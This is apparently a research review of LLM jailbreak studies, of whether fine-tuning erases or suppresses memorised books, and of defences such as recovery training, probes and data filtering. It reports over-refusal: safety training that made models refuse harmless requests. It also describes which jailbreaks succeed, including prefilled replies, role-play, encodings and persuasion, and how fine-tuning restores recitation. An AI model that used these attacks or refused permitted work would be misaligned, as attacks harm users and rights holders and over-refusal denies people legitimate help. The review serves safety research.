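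Reasoning alone is not enough to prevent unsafe responses, since the models that imitated R1 also reasoned. One of them was a version of Llama 3.1 70B that DeepSeek had trained further. When the added text was at the end of the prompt, the original Llama model gave unsafe responses to 7.9 per cent of one set of requests, and DeepSeek's version did so for 58.6 per cent. Training on general reasoning had apparently weakened the model's safety behaviour, as one would expect if reasoning and safety are competing objectives.

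For models that can switch reasoning on or off, the results were mixed. On one test set without the added text, four such models gave unsafe responses 16.3 per cent of the time with reasoning and 9.3 per cent without it. Much of this difference comes from the scoring, because Li and colleagues counted a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer was. With reasoning on, the answers alone were unsafe 10.8 per cent of the time. The judge also sometimes flagged reasoning that only discussed a harmful request before refusing it. Even so, Qwen3 32B gave clearly more unsafe answers with reasoning (13.3 per cent) than without it (7.0 per cent).

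Reasoning helped more consistently against response prefixes. With the strongest prefix, gpt-oss-120b gave unsafe responses to 35.2 per cent of one set of requests when it did not reason and to none when it did. Some models recovered partway through their reasoning and refused.

Millière is therefore right that a general ability to reason does not make a model safe. His stronger claim, that current methods can't produce anything like deliberation about norms, seems less certain. He describes a promising method called deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI trained o1 to reason about its written safety policies, though o1 still failed against 28 per cent of the strongest attacks in one benchmark. The later success of the gpt-oss models suggests that what a model learns to reason about matters, but Li and colleagues did not isolate the cause.

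### Which attacks worked in the 2026 comparison

The most successful attacks that change only the user's prompt were role-play, instructions that dictate how the reply begins or suppress refusals, and strings found by automated search. One role-play template, which had succeeded with 75 per cent of requests on GPT-4 in 2023, now succeeded every time on four of the models, including Gemma 3 27B, whose family ranked among the three safest overall. Weaknesses varied widely between models. Attacks involving Base64 raised the success rate on Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking 4.4-fold, although that model ranked second for safety.

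Response prefixes were far more effective than the same text in the user's prompt. Placing the stronger version of the text at the end of the prompt raised the average rate of unsafe responses by 5.0 percentage points for models that answered directly and 2.8 points for those that reasoned. Placing it at the start of the reply raised the rates by 41.4 and 34.6 points. The two inputs differ only in whether the text comes before or after the template's marker for the assistant's turn.

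Li and colleagues also tried this attack on seven commercial models, one of them through two interfaces. The table gives the share of unsafe responses on AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Model | Plain request | With an added opening |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, text-completion interface | 40.58% | 93.46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, chat interface | 1.73% | 59.62% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.77% | 83.85% |
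| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1.54% | 75.77% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2.50% | 7.31% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92% | 3.46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.73% | 1.15% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.19% | 0.19% |

DeepSeek V3.2's first row shows how much the template matters, since the model gave many unsafe responses even to plain requests through the text-completion interface. The low figures at the bottom of the table are harder to interpret. Claude's service let users supply the opening of the model's reply, and the researchers adapted the same message format for most of the other services. Some of those services may have passed the opening to the model as an earlier message instead of the start of its reply, which would make the attack much weaker. A short opening is also a milder test than the long harmful passages that worked against Claude Sonnet 4 in the experiments with repeated assistant markers.

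### Results from later in 2026

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three newer Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. Some attacks used fixed templates, which included encodings, split-up words, role-play and requests in the form of an encyclopaedia article. In a persuasion attack, another model rewrote each request once to make it sound justified. In a search attack, the other model kept revising its prompts in response to the target's replies. An attempt counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful.

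| Attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewrite | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Search with feedback | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

In 2023, some fixed templates worked on a third or more of requests to the best models. They have since nearly disappeared, as one would expect if developers had added well-known attacks to their safety data, although filters outside the model could also be responsible. The templates exploited both competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, so developers have evidently reduced both kinds of failure. The remaining attacks are the kind Millière thought hardest to stop, which use ordinary wording and a context that makes a harmful request seem reasonable.

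Newer models are not always safer. Fable 5.1 was much more open to persuasion than Fable 5, though the size of the gap is uncertain because Franco used a different attacking model against Fable 5.1. Fable 5 also returned nothing to 44 per cent of the persuasion and search attempts. When Franco counted only attempts that got a reply, search succeeded about equally often against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, at 10.1 and 9.7 per cent. Persuasion success rates still differed clearly, at 3.1 per cent for Opus 4.8, 0.7 for Fable 5 and 9.5 for Fable 5.1.

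Franco also read a sample of Fable 5.1's harmful replies to persuasive prompts. About a fifth opened with a refusal, a defensive remark or an educational framing, and most of these then supplied what the attacker had asked for. Opening with a refusal had made older base models nearly safe, but it did not reliably stop Fable 5.1 from complying.

Small open models are still vulnerable to simple disguises. In November, Niloy and Rahaman tested seven such models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, for *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026). Encoded or otherwise obscured requests got at least partly harmful replies 62.3 per cent of the time, and hypothetical scenarios got them 53.4 per cent of the time. But the small model that judged the replies rated only 7.1 per cent of those to obscured requests as fully harmful, and a preliminary human check found much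 lower rates of harm.

The same study shows how easily such tests go wrong. A simpler scoring program made Llama 3.1 8B look more than twice as vulnerable as Llama 3 8B. The program identified refusals by their wording but missed those with curly apostrophes, which Llama 3.1 8B often used.

### What the view predicts

If attacks exploit gaps in the coverage of safety training, models should fail less often on the kinds of input that developers add to the safety data but continue to fail on other kinds. The location views do not predict this, because if all refusals depended on one mechanism, strengthening it should help against every attack that acts on it, whatever the wording.

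Claude v1.3 fits the prediction well. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and every role-play attack that Wei and colleagues tried on it failed. Yet for each of the 32 requests, at least one of their other attacks succeeded. Claude also refused a harmless request when it came in one of these role-play prompts, so the role-play training had gone too far.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the prediction by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on refusals of past-tense requests. They used 50 harmful requests for training and another 50 for the test. When 5 per cent of the training examples were refusals and the rest were ordinary conversations, the attack's success rate fell from 74 per cent to zero, but the model wrongly refused 22 per cent of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests, up from 3 per cent. With 2 per cent refusals, the attack succeeded 24 per cent of the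 time, and wrong refusals rose only to 6 per cent.

Training on a wider range of attacks can also help against attacks that are not in the training data. *TRIDENT* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the same harmful instructions in different disguises, was safest when the disguises were varied. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) reports that a model trained on several kinds of jailbreak resisted two unseen kinds better than a model trained on one. But the model trained on several kinds also had more training examples, and one of the "unseen" attacks closely resembles an attack in its training data.

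Fine-tuned models seem to handle new requests more easily than new disguises. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak research, describes fine-tuning two older models on a public set of harmful requests. Attack success fell by 27.9 per cent on that set and by 26.1 per cent on a new set, so nearly all of the benefit carried over.

The view also implies that the choice of safety data should affect which prompts succeed. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested this by comparing models prompt by prompt. Changing the safety data altered which prompts succeeded more than repeating the training with the same data did. Almost all of this change was on one of the two collections of prompts. There was very little on the other, which consisted of jailbreaks written by people. The experiment covered three base models and only one alternative set of safety data.

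*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) provides the clearest evidence against the view that attacks succeed only because safety training lacks examples of them. Researchers trained a model to refuse some kinds of harmful unfinished text, and it became more vulnerable to most of the kinds they had left out. They suggest that the model learned surface patterns instead of a general idea of harm, and that stopping to refuse conflicts with its pretrained tendency to continue a text coherently. If so, the refusal training conflicted with the pretraining objective, and more examples of the same sort might not help.

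## Whether fine-tuning erases memorised text or suppresses it

A chat model that no longer recites a memorised passage may have lost it, or may still hold it but rarely produce it. The view that fine-tuning leaves knowledge intact implies that the model still holds the passage. The other views could be true even if fine-tuning erased a lot of memorised text, because most jailbreaks depend on a model's general abilities rather than on any particular passage.

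Erasure and suppression can look the same from outside because exact recitation is easily disrupted. Suppose a model gives each correct token of a 50-token passage the same probability, and the software samples each token at random from the model's probabilities. At a probability of 0.994, the model completes the passage about three times in four, but at 0.935 it does so only 3.5 per cent of the time. Fine-tuning could therefore almost stop a recitation while the correct token remained by far the most likely at every step.

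A better test is how easily further training restores the text. If training on other material brings a passage back, the model must have kept it. If the model has to be trained on the passage as much as a model that had never seen it, fine-tuning had erased it for practical purposes.

### Strings that ChatGPT had already recited

Nasr and colleagues used the repeated-word attack to collect a sample of text that ChatGPT had certainly memorised. They then gave gpt-3.5-turbo the true opening of each of the 1,000 longest recited strings and checked whether it produced the last 50 tokens. It reproduced them exactly for 3.5 per cent of the strings, and with up to five tokens wrong for another 4 per cent. The less conversational gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct completed 75 per cent exactly and 84 per cent to within five words.

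For more than 90% of the strings, the chat model could not complete text that it had produced in answer to a different prompt. An auditor with access only to the chat model would have concluded that it had memorised almost none of them.

This is a serious problem for audits. Testers often prompt a model with the true openings of passages and treat the share it completes as a rough upper limit on what an attacker could extract. That was reasonable for GPT-Neo 6B, where the attack recovered about a third of the text that the test had found. With ChatGPT, however, the test found only 35 of 1,000 strings that an attacker had already extracted, so a low score from a chat model is not an upper limit on what it might recite.

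Nasr and colleagues suspect that OpenAI checked gpt-3.5-turbo for privacy risks before launch, since its public descriptions of GPT-4 and Copilot include such checks. The researchers recommend running these checks on the base model. If OpenAI ran them only on the chat model, the results would have been misleadingly good.

The experiment shows that suppression happens, but it can't rule out erasure. The list contains only strings that ChatGPT could still recite after fine-tuning, so it excludes any text that fine-tuning had erased. The low score reflects the chat template as well as the fine-tuning.

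The instruct model failed to reproduce a quarter of the strings, although its sibling model had memorised all of them and the two probably shared most of their pretraining. The instruct model may have lost those strings, or it may have needed a different prompt to produce them.

### Fine-tuning that restores recitation

For the 2025 version of their study, Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned chat models to complete text instead of replying to it. They used two sets of 1,000 examples, one from The Pile and one made up of strings that ChatGPT had recited under the repeated-word attack. They then gave each model 1,000 random snippets of Wikipedia and measured the share of its output that was recited passages, excluding any that were in the fine-tuning examples.

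| Model | Without chat training | Chat model as released | Fine-tuned on documents from The Pile | Fine-tuned on recited strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.48% (instruct model) | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | not tested | 0.60% | 4.80% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.11% (base model) | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

A thousand short examples can't teach a model passages that they don't contain, so the recited text must have survived the original chat training. In a second test, the researchers gave the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models the openings of recited strings that they had kept out of the fine-tuning data. The models completed the next 50 tokens exactly for over 75 per cent of these strings. The instruct model had a similar success rate on a different sample, the 1,000 longest strings.

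The fine-tuned models were much less successful with text that OpenAI may never have used for training. They completed 50 tokens exactly for about 4 per cent of excerpts from published books. A fine-tuned GPT-4 also reproduced parts of several *New York Times* articles.

After being fine-tuned on recited strings, GPT-3.5 recited nearly seven times as much as the instruct model. This is more than one would expect if this fine-tuning had only undone the chat training, so the examples probably also taught the model to prefer memorised text to new text. The amount a model recites is a poor measure of how much it has memorised, because the choice of 1,000 examples changed GPT-3.5's recitation rate fourfold.

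Llama 2 is the only model in the table with a public base version, and its results are less clear. Training on recited strings brought the chat model back to 35 per cent of the base model's rate. Training on documents from The Pile brought it back to only 3 per cent, with recited text in 4 of 1,000 replies. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the chat model may hold more memorised text that is hard to extract. But these figures don't rule out that Meta's fine-tuning also erased some memorised text.

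### The study of 81 books

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the March 2026 study whose headline figures Cooper disputes, was a larger test. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand a plot summary into a passage of 300 to 500 words. They then gave the models summaries of passages from 81 test books. For 30 of the books, the fine-tuning data consisted of other works by the same author. For the other 51, by 32 authors, it consisted only of books by the novelist Haruki Murakami.

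The researchers collected 100 replies to each summary and compared them with the whole book. A word in the book counts as covered if it is part of a run of at least five words that also appears in one of the replies. The researchers first removed matches with phrases of five or more words in the prompt. For a book of $N$ words, the score is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of covered words}}{N}.$$

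Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.36 per cent, and its longest match was 26 words. After fine-tuning, the average across the three models was 35 per cent for the books by authors they had trained on and 49 per cent for the others. GPT-4o reached 91.9 per cent on *Coraline* and 85.9 per cent on *Twilight*, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 85.1 per cent on *Sapiens*. The longest match in a single reply was 467 words, from *The Hunger Games*.

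When the researchers replaced Murakami with randomly chosen authors, each book's coverage stayed nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two sets of scores. Coverage depended much more on the book being tested than on the choice of author. It was higher for books with more ratings on the website Goodreads, and these books probably appear more often in the training data.

Two further controls used *The Handmaid's Tale* as the test book. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels led to about as much recitation as fine-tuning on Murakami. Fine-tuning on the same number of machine-written stories raised coverage only slightly and produced almost no long matches. The researchers conclude that the fine-tuning text has to resemble the pretraining data, as Woolf's novels almost certainly do. They cite Kotha and Liang, who found that repeating pretraining data during fine-tuning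 restores knowledge even for unrelated tasks.

The most direct comparison used Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta has released both its base and chat versions. The researchers tested the same books at three stages:

| Version of Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Base model | up to 92.0% |
| Chat model | 10.5–24.5% |
| Chat model after fine-tuning on Murakami | 49.7–80.3% |

The base model also produced matches of up to 2,680 words. Two French novels followed the same pattern, although the fine-tuning was entirely in English. This comparison avoids the main weakness of the ChatGPT experiment because it starts from what the base model had memorised, not from what the chat model could still recite. Most of the lost coverage came back. As with Llama 2, the rest may have been erased, or the new training may not have been enough to restore it.

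### Short matches and detailed prompts

Cooper rightly objects that the headline figures count very short matches. After GPT-4o was trained on Murakami, its coverage of *The Love Hypothesis*, a romance novel, rose from 5 to 43 per cent, but its longest match with the book was 17 words. Most of the rise probably came from the model learning to write more like a novelist, which makes matches such as "she looked up at him" more common.

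The researchers estimated how much coverage could arise by chance. Average coverage was 0.9 per cent when they compared books with unrelated books, and 11.1 per cent when they compared books with the fine-tuned models' replies about unrelated books. The second figure is higher than the original GPT-4o's score on the correct books, which suggests that fine-tuning makes chance matches more common. It is probably still too low a baseline, since a reply about the correct scene would share names, objects and actions with the book.

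Long matches are much better evidence than short ones. In the 51 books by other authors, about 77 per cent of the covered words were in matches of five to nine words, and only 5.6 per cent were in matches of 50 words or more. So the models recited, on average, roughly 3 per cent of a book in long passages. For books by authors they had trained on, the figure was about 0.6 per cent.

Some books were far above these averages. In GPT-4o's replies, matches of at least 50 words covered 69 per cent of *Coraline* and 44 per cent of both *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Common phrasing can't plausibly explain that much overlap. The study is therefore strong evidence that some famous books survive chat training almost whole, though it provides only weak evidence about most of the others.

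Another possible explanation, that the summaries revealed the wording, is nearly ruled out for the long matches. The researchers measured how closely each summary resembled its passage in four ways, including shared words and names, and compared this with the longest match in the replies. Across 73,170 combinations of passage and model, no correlation was above 0.09. The evidence is weaker for short matches because the researchers correlated only the longest match for each passage.

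The models also often recited a passage other than the one summarised. This was true of about 40 per cent of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words, 21 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 14 per cent of DeepSeek-V3.1's. One summary of *The Remains of the Day*, about a butler's debates on the meaning of dignity, led DeepSeek-V3.1 to recite a later passage on the same subject, whose wording could not have come from the summary.

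### Output filters

A filter outside the model can make it look as if fine-tuning has suppressed or erased a text. Google's recitation filter often replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies with empty ones, which lowered some of the model's scores. Its longest match with *A Game of Thrones* was 109 words, compared with 444 for GPT-4o and 452 for DeepSeek-V3.1. The filter may account for much of that gap, so the study probably underestimates how much Gemini 2.5 Pro had memorised.

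A filter probably does not explain the low scores before fine-tuning. In the published examples, the original GPT-4o wrote complete scenes that followed the plot in its own wording, rather than returning empty or interrupted replies. The Llama weights are also public, so anyone can run that model without a company's filter.

### Whether the new training taught a skill

The writing task may have taught the models a new ability, reciting a passage from a description of its plot. A base model might not do this well either, since web pages seldom contain a summary followed by the full text. If the task did teach this ability, the rise in GPT-4o's scores partly reflects it and overstates how much the original chat training had suppressed.

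The prompt makes this more likely, because it was a request for a passage in the author's style, which a good assistant would answer by writing something new. In preliminary tests in the study of 81 books, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved like GPT-4o before fine-tuning, yet it recited about three quarters of a Harry Potter novel when Ahmed and colleagues asked it to continue the opening. Its failure to recite from a summary was therefore not evidence that it had lost memorised text or that its chat training prevented recitation.

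Fine-tuning on machine-written stories was meant to test the skill explanation. It used the same task and the same number of examples but brought out little memorised text, so practice at the task is not enough to bring it out. However, the stories differed from Woolf's novels in style as well as being less likely to appear in the pretraining data. Training on them may have taught the models to write in a machine-like style, which would make it harder for them to recite a novelist's work. The researchers also ran this control on only one book.

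Other training can increase recitation without teaching a model to write out passages. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that models rewarded only for correct answers to harmless factual questions afterwards disclosed more memorised personal data, whether or not the prompt asked for particular details. The largest model had the largest absolute increase. The training may still have taught a general skill of recalling things from pretraining, so the result doesn't rule out a learned skill as the explanation.

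But even if the skill is new, a model that learns to recite *Coraline* by practising on Murakami must already have had the text of *Coraline* in its weights. The skill explanation therefore counts against the claim that chat training had suppressed all of the recovered text, but it does not support the claim that chat training had erased it. Linear probes for refused facts also suggest that chat training does not erase those facts.

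### Forgetting during long training

The *Hubble* and Pythia experiments showed that models forget memorised text. Chat training usually omits the passages that pretraining repeated, so it might gradually erase the model's memory of them.

Nasr and colleagues think that chat training is usually too short to erase memorised text. They cite findings that a model can take several passes over its training data to forget such text, while pretraining often lasts orders of magnitude longer than fine-tuning. Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on about 130 times as many tokens as it was fine-tuned on. In *Hubble*, by contrast, the model did forget text, but it had three quarters of the training run in which to do so.

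Token counts are only a rough guide. A fine-tuning run with larger parameter updates could do more damage per token, and passages the model has barely memorised should disappear first. Developers are also spending more on post-training, which could make accidental forgetting more common. Still, a famous novel that appeared hundreds of times in pretraining seems likely to survive any ordinary chat training, unless the developer uses an unlearning method to remove it.

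### Why the answer matters in copyright law

More than a hundred pending lawsuits accuse generative AI of infringing copyright, and courts have begun to consider whether a model contains copies of the works it trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, while the High Court in London found that the image generator Stable Diffusion did not store its training images. No US court had decided the question when Lemley and Cooper published *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* in 2026. They expect courts to find a copy only if the work is straightforward to extract. Under that test, a developer could benefit from suppressing a text without erasing it, but only if the suppression is hard to undo. Cheap fine-tuning that restores whole chapters would weaken the defence, although a court might not consider fine-tuning a straightforward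 way to extract a book. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, co-written by a copyright scholar, adds that a copy in the weights could expose a developer to claims wherever it distributes the model, even if it trained the model in a country that allowed this. The paper also argues that weak safeguards could undermine a fair-use defence in the United States, where two rulings in 2025 favoured AI companies partly because there was no evidence that their models reproduced the plaintiffs' books.

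### What would settle the question for closed models

A company could answer most of the question by testing the same passages on its base model, its chat model and a further fine-tuned version of the chat model. It should turn off its output filters and count only long matches. It should also test new books by the same authors, published after the training cutoff. All 81 books in the 2026 study came out before the cutoff, so the study could not measure a model's coverage of books it was not trained on.

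Some passages would probably come back only in part or not at all. For these, the company could measure how quickly the chat model relearns them. Psychologists have used this method on people since the nineteenth century, because someone who can't recall a poem may still relearn it faster than a new one. If the model needs $n_{\text{old}}$ repetitions to relearn a passage that its base version had memorised, and $n_{\text{new}}$ to learn a similar passage it has never seen, the saving is

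$$S = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{old}}}{n_{\text{new}}}.$$

If the model needs 10 repetitions to relearn the old passage and 40 to learn the new one, the saving is 0.75, and the model had retained much of the old passage. A saving near zero would be good evidence of erasure if the two passages were equally hard to learn.

Outsiders can sometimes prove that a closed model retains a memorised passage, but not that it has lost one. If the company lets customers fine-tune the model, and doing so makes it reproduce the passage again, they have shown that the passage survived. If the attempt fails, the passage may be gone, but the customers may also have used the wrong training data, or a filter may have blocked them. Proving that the passage is gone would require access to the base model, or to the probabilities that the base and fine-tuned models assign to the passage. The company could give an independent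 auditor that access without releasing the base model publicly.

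## Whether the gap can be closed by deeper training or by removing knowledge

Developers usually train a model to refuse harmful requests after it has acquired almost all its knowledge. The gap between what the model can produce and what it normally will produce may come from the particular way they do this, in which case better safety training should close it. Or it may come from adding safety after knowledge, in which case developers would have to keep the knowledge out of the model. Researchers have tried both kinds of remedy, and most have side effects, usually refusals of harmless requests or the loss of useful abilities.

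### Training a model to recover from a bad start

Ordinary refusal training makes a harmful answer unlikely mainly by making its first few words unlikely. If $h_1$ is the first token of a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$, and $h_{>1}$ is the rest of the answer, then

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x)\, P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1).$$

The product $P(h_1 \mid x)\,P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$ is close to zero whenever $P(h_1 \mid x)$ is, even if the model would certainly finish the answer once it had started. If an attacker supplies the opening, the probability that the model completes the answer is just $P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$.

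Qi and colleagues therefore trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B to refuse partway through. They collected 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$, and trained the model to produce $r$ after the first $k$ tokens of $h$. Half the time $k$ was zero, and otherwise it was a random number from 1 to 100. The resulting examples break off in the middle of dangerous instructions and apologise. To preserve the model's other behaviour, the researchers also trained it on harmless requests $x'$ with its own earlier replies $y'$, and minimised

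$$0.2\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + 0.8\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log P(y' \mid x')\big].$$

The table shows how often each attack succeeded before and after this training.

| Attack | Original chat model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| String found by automated search | 36.5% | 18.4% |
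| Repeated sampling with varied settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The cost was small. On ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8 to 49.5 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues later tested a version of Gemma 2 9B with the same kind of training on much longer harmful openings. Given 500 tokens, it refused between 47 and 61 per cent of the time, depending on the set of requests, while the ordinary chat model almost never refused. The training therefore had some effect well beyond 100 tokens, but the effect weakened as the openings got longer. The training did not help against AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the prompt automatically, which succeeded 94 per cent of the time against the recovery-trained model and 92 per cent against the ordinary one.

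The improvement was also easy to lose. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the recovery-trained model on harmless instructions, its refusal rate with a 100-token opening fell from 90 to 10 per cent after 50 steps. But Qi and colleagues had found that recovery training made Llama 2 more resistant to damage from harmless fine-tuning. Both results could be right if such fine-tuning removes the ability to recover from a bad start sooner than the tendency to refuse plain requests.

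A company that lets customers fine-tune its model can restrict what the fine-tuning changes. Qi and colleagues designed a training objective that multiplies the usual push on token $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1 + e^{-\beta_t \Delta_t}}, \qquad \Delta_t = \log \frac{P_{\text{original}}(y_t)}{P_{\text{new}}(y_t)},$$

where $P_{\text{original}}$ is the probability before fine-tuning and $P_{\text{new}}$ is the current one. They set $\beta_t$ to 2 for the second to fifth tokens of the reply and to 0.1 for tokens after the fifth. Once fine-tuning has made a token about seven times likelier than before, $\Delta_t$ is $-2$. The weight is then 0.04 for an early token, which almost stops the training, and 0.90 for a later one.

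After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 88.9 per cent of requests, compared with 4.6 per cent after fine-tuning with the restricted objective. The restriction reduced Llama 2's improvement from fine-tuning on school maths problems (37.4 per cent correct instead of 41.7), but not Gemma 7B's. The restriction can't protect an open model, because anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them with any objective.

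### Ordering the safety examples by difficulty

Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, left the replies as they were and changed the order in which the model saw them. They used direct preference optimization on pairs of safe and unsafe replies. This method penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself. They first had the untrained model answer each prompt. If its answer was closer in meaning to the safe reply than to the unsafe one, the pair counted as easy. With $\hat{y}$ as the model's answer, $y^+$ as the safe reply, $y^-$ as the unsafe one and $e$ as a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, the score is

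$$m = \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^+}) - \cos(e_{\hat{y}}, e_{y^-}).$$

Training ran in three stages, from high scores to low ones. Each stage gradually added harder pairs to the pool, and between stages the latest version of the model became the new reference copy.

The researchers started from versions of Llama 3 8B, Qwen3 8B and Yi 1.5 9B from which other people had removed the safety behaviour. To find out how deep the new training went, they took 200 unsafe replies and measured how much less likely each token $y_t$ had become:

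$$\delta(t) = \log P_{\text{untrained}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log P_{\text{trained}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This suppression averaged 3.3 over positions 20 to 100 after training in random order and 9.0 after training in order of difficulty. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, the typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely in the first case and 8,000 times in the second.

The average success rate across five jailbreak attacks fell from 37.4 per cent with random order to 20.9 per cent with the curriculum. When the attacker supplied a harmful opening, the rate fell from 60.0 to 23.5 per cent on Qwen3 8B and from 41.6 to 29.1 per cent on Llama 3 8B. These improvements are smaller than one might expect from the suppression figures. A model trained to suppress one wording of a harmful answer can still produce another. Updating the reference copy also lets the model drift further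 from its starting point, which may account for some of the extra suppression.

The training appears to have few side effects. Scores on two tests of general ability changed by about 3 points at most, and the models wrongly refused almost none of the prompts in XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Kumar and colleagues trained only small add-on weights, and their main experiments used models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to full-scale safety training.

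Their clean-up of the training data may matter as much as the ordering. In one widely used safety dataset, 82.2 per cent of the replies marked as preferred were unsafe, because "preferred" meant only the safer of two replies. In another, 87.2 per cent of the rejected replies were safe. A developer who trained on these labels unchecked would often have rewarded harmful answers. Part of the gap may therefore come from poor data rather than shallow training.

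### Moving the decision into a written assessment

*ShallowDefend* (October 2026) takes as given that a short opening determines the rest of the output, and uses that opening for the written assessment and the decision to comply or refuse. It targets attacks spread over several messages that each look innocent.

The researchers built their training conversations from requests known to be harmful or harmless, so a simple program could check whether the model's final decision was correct. In another version, a second model judged the reply itself, and the defended model could also redirect the user. The first column of figures gives the share of safe replies, averaged over five sets of multi-message attacks. The other two columns give the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts that the model refused.

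| Model and training | Safe replies under attack | Refused, XSTest | Refused, XSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, decision checked by program | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reply judged by model | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 8B, original | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3 8B, decision checked by program | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3 8B, reply judged by model | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% |

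Wrong refusals rose by a factor of 1.7 to 3.7, and three of the four trained models refused at least half of the harmless prompts in XSB. *ShallowDefend* describes this drawback as modest, which understates it. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

Most of the method's benefit comes from the decision. When the researchers removed it and kept the assessment, the model did worse on attacks written by people than the original model had. Overwriting the decision could make the reply safer or less safe. An attacker who can supply the start of a reply might therefore supply a decision to comply, although training made the reply somewhat resistant to this. The attacks in the study followed fixed scripts, so nobody has yet measured how well the method works against an attacker who adapts to it. Even the scripted attacks written by people got unsafe replies from the trained models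 between 25 and 42 per cent of the time.

### Any-Depth Alignment

Zhang and colleagues' method, Any-Depth Alignment, does not change the model's weights and relies on the effect of inserting the assistant marker into a harmful reply. In one version, the software that runs the model pauses at regular intervals, inserts the marker into a copy of the conversation and has the model generate up to 20 tokens. If these contain a refusal, the software ends the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply.

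The other version is faster and more accurate. It feeds in the marker, reads the model's hidden state at that point and applies a linear probe that classifies the conversation as harmful or harmless. With 500 tokens of a harmful answer supplied, the probe stopped Gemma 2 9B at least 99.7 per cent of the time on all four sets of requests. The version that waits for a written refusal stopped it between 79.2 and 93.6 per cent of the time. The probe also cut the average success rate of four prompt-based attacks on Gemma 2 from over 50 per cent to 2 per cent, including the rewriting attack that recovery training had failed to stop.

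The probe raised few false alarms, flagging 0.4 per cent of the replies to XSTest and at most 1.8 per cent on any of seven ordinary benchmarks. Users would see more than 0.4 per cent of the XSTest questions refused, because Gemma 2 refuses 14 per cent of them without the probe. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds regardless of the reply's length, whereas a separate safety model took nearly half a second to check a reply of 10,000 tokens.

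The probe still stopped about 90 per cent of harmful replies from a Gemma 2 model that the researchers had further fine-tuned on harmful examples. This fine-tuning had removed most of the model's tendency to refuse, but the model still contained the information needed to recognise harm.

Any-Depth Alignment is closer to a monitor than to a change in the model. Like an output filter, it works only while the company running the model keeps it switched on, and a few harmful words may reach the user before it acts. Someone with the weights can leave it out. It limits what an attacker can get from a commercial service, but the model can still write everything it could before.

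### Filtering the pretraining data

A model can't reveal information it never learned, so one approach is to filter the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents about biological topics that could help someone cause harm. A program searched for terms from a list and sent any document containing at least two of them to a small classifier, which decided whether to remove it. This two-stage filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, about 8 per cent of the pretraining collection.

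The researchers used a public multiple-choice test of related but harmless knowledge. Always picking the longest answer would score 46 per cent, so they dropped the questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also tested the models by scoring each answer separately, and by this measure the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

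The filtered models then resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had usually failed within a few hundred steps. The researchers also fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text, which contains almost none of the missing biology. A model whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after pretraining quickly recovered it, but the filtered models did not acquire it. The Wikipedia text could hardly have taught the biology, so the suppressed model must have retained it.

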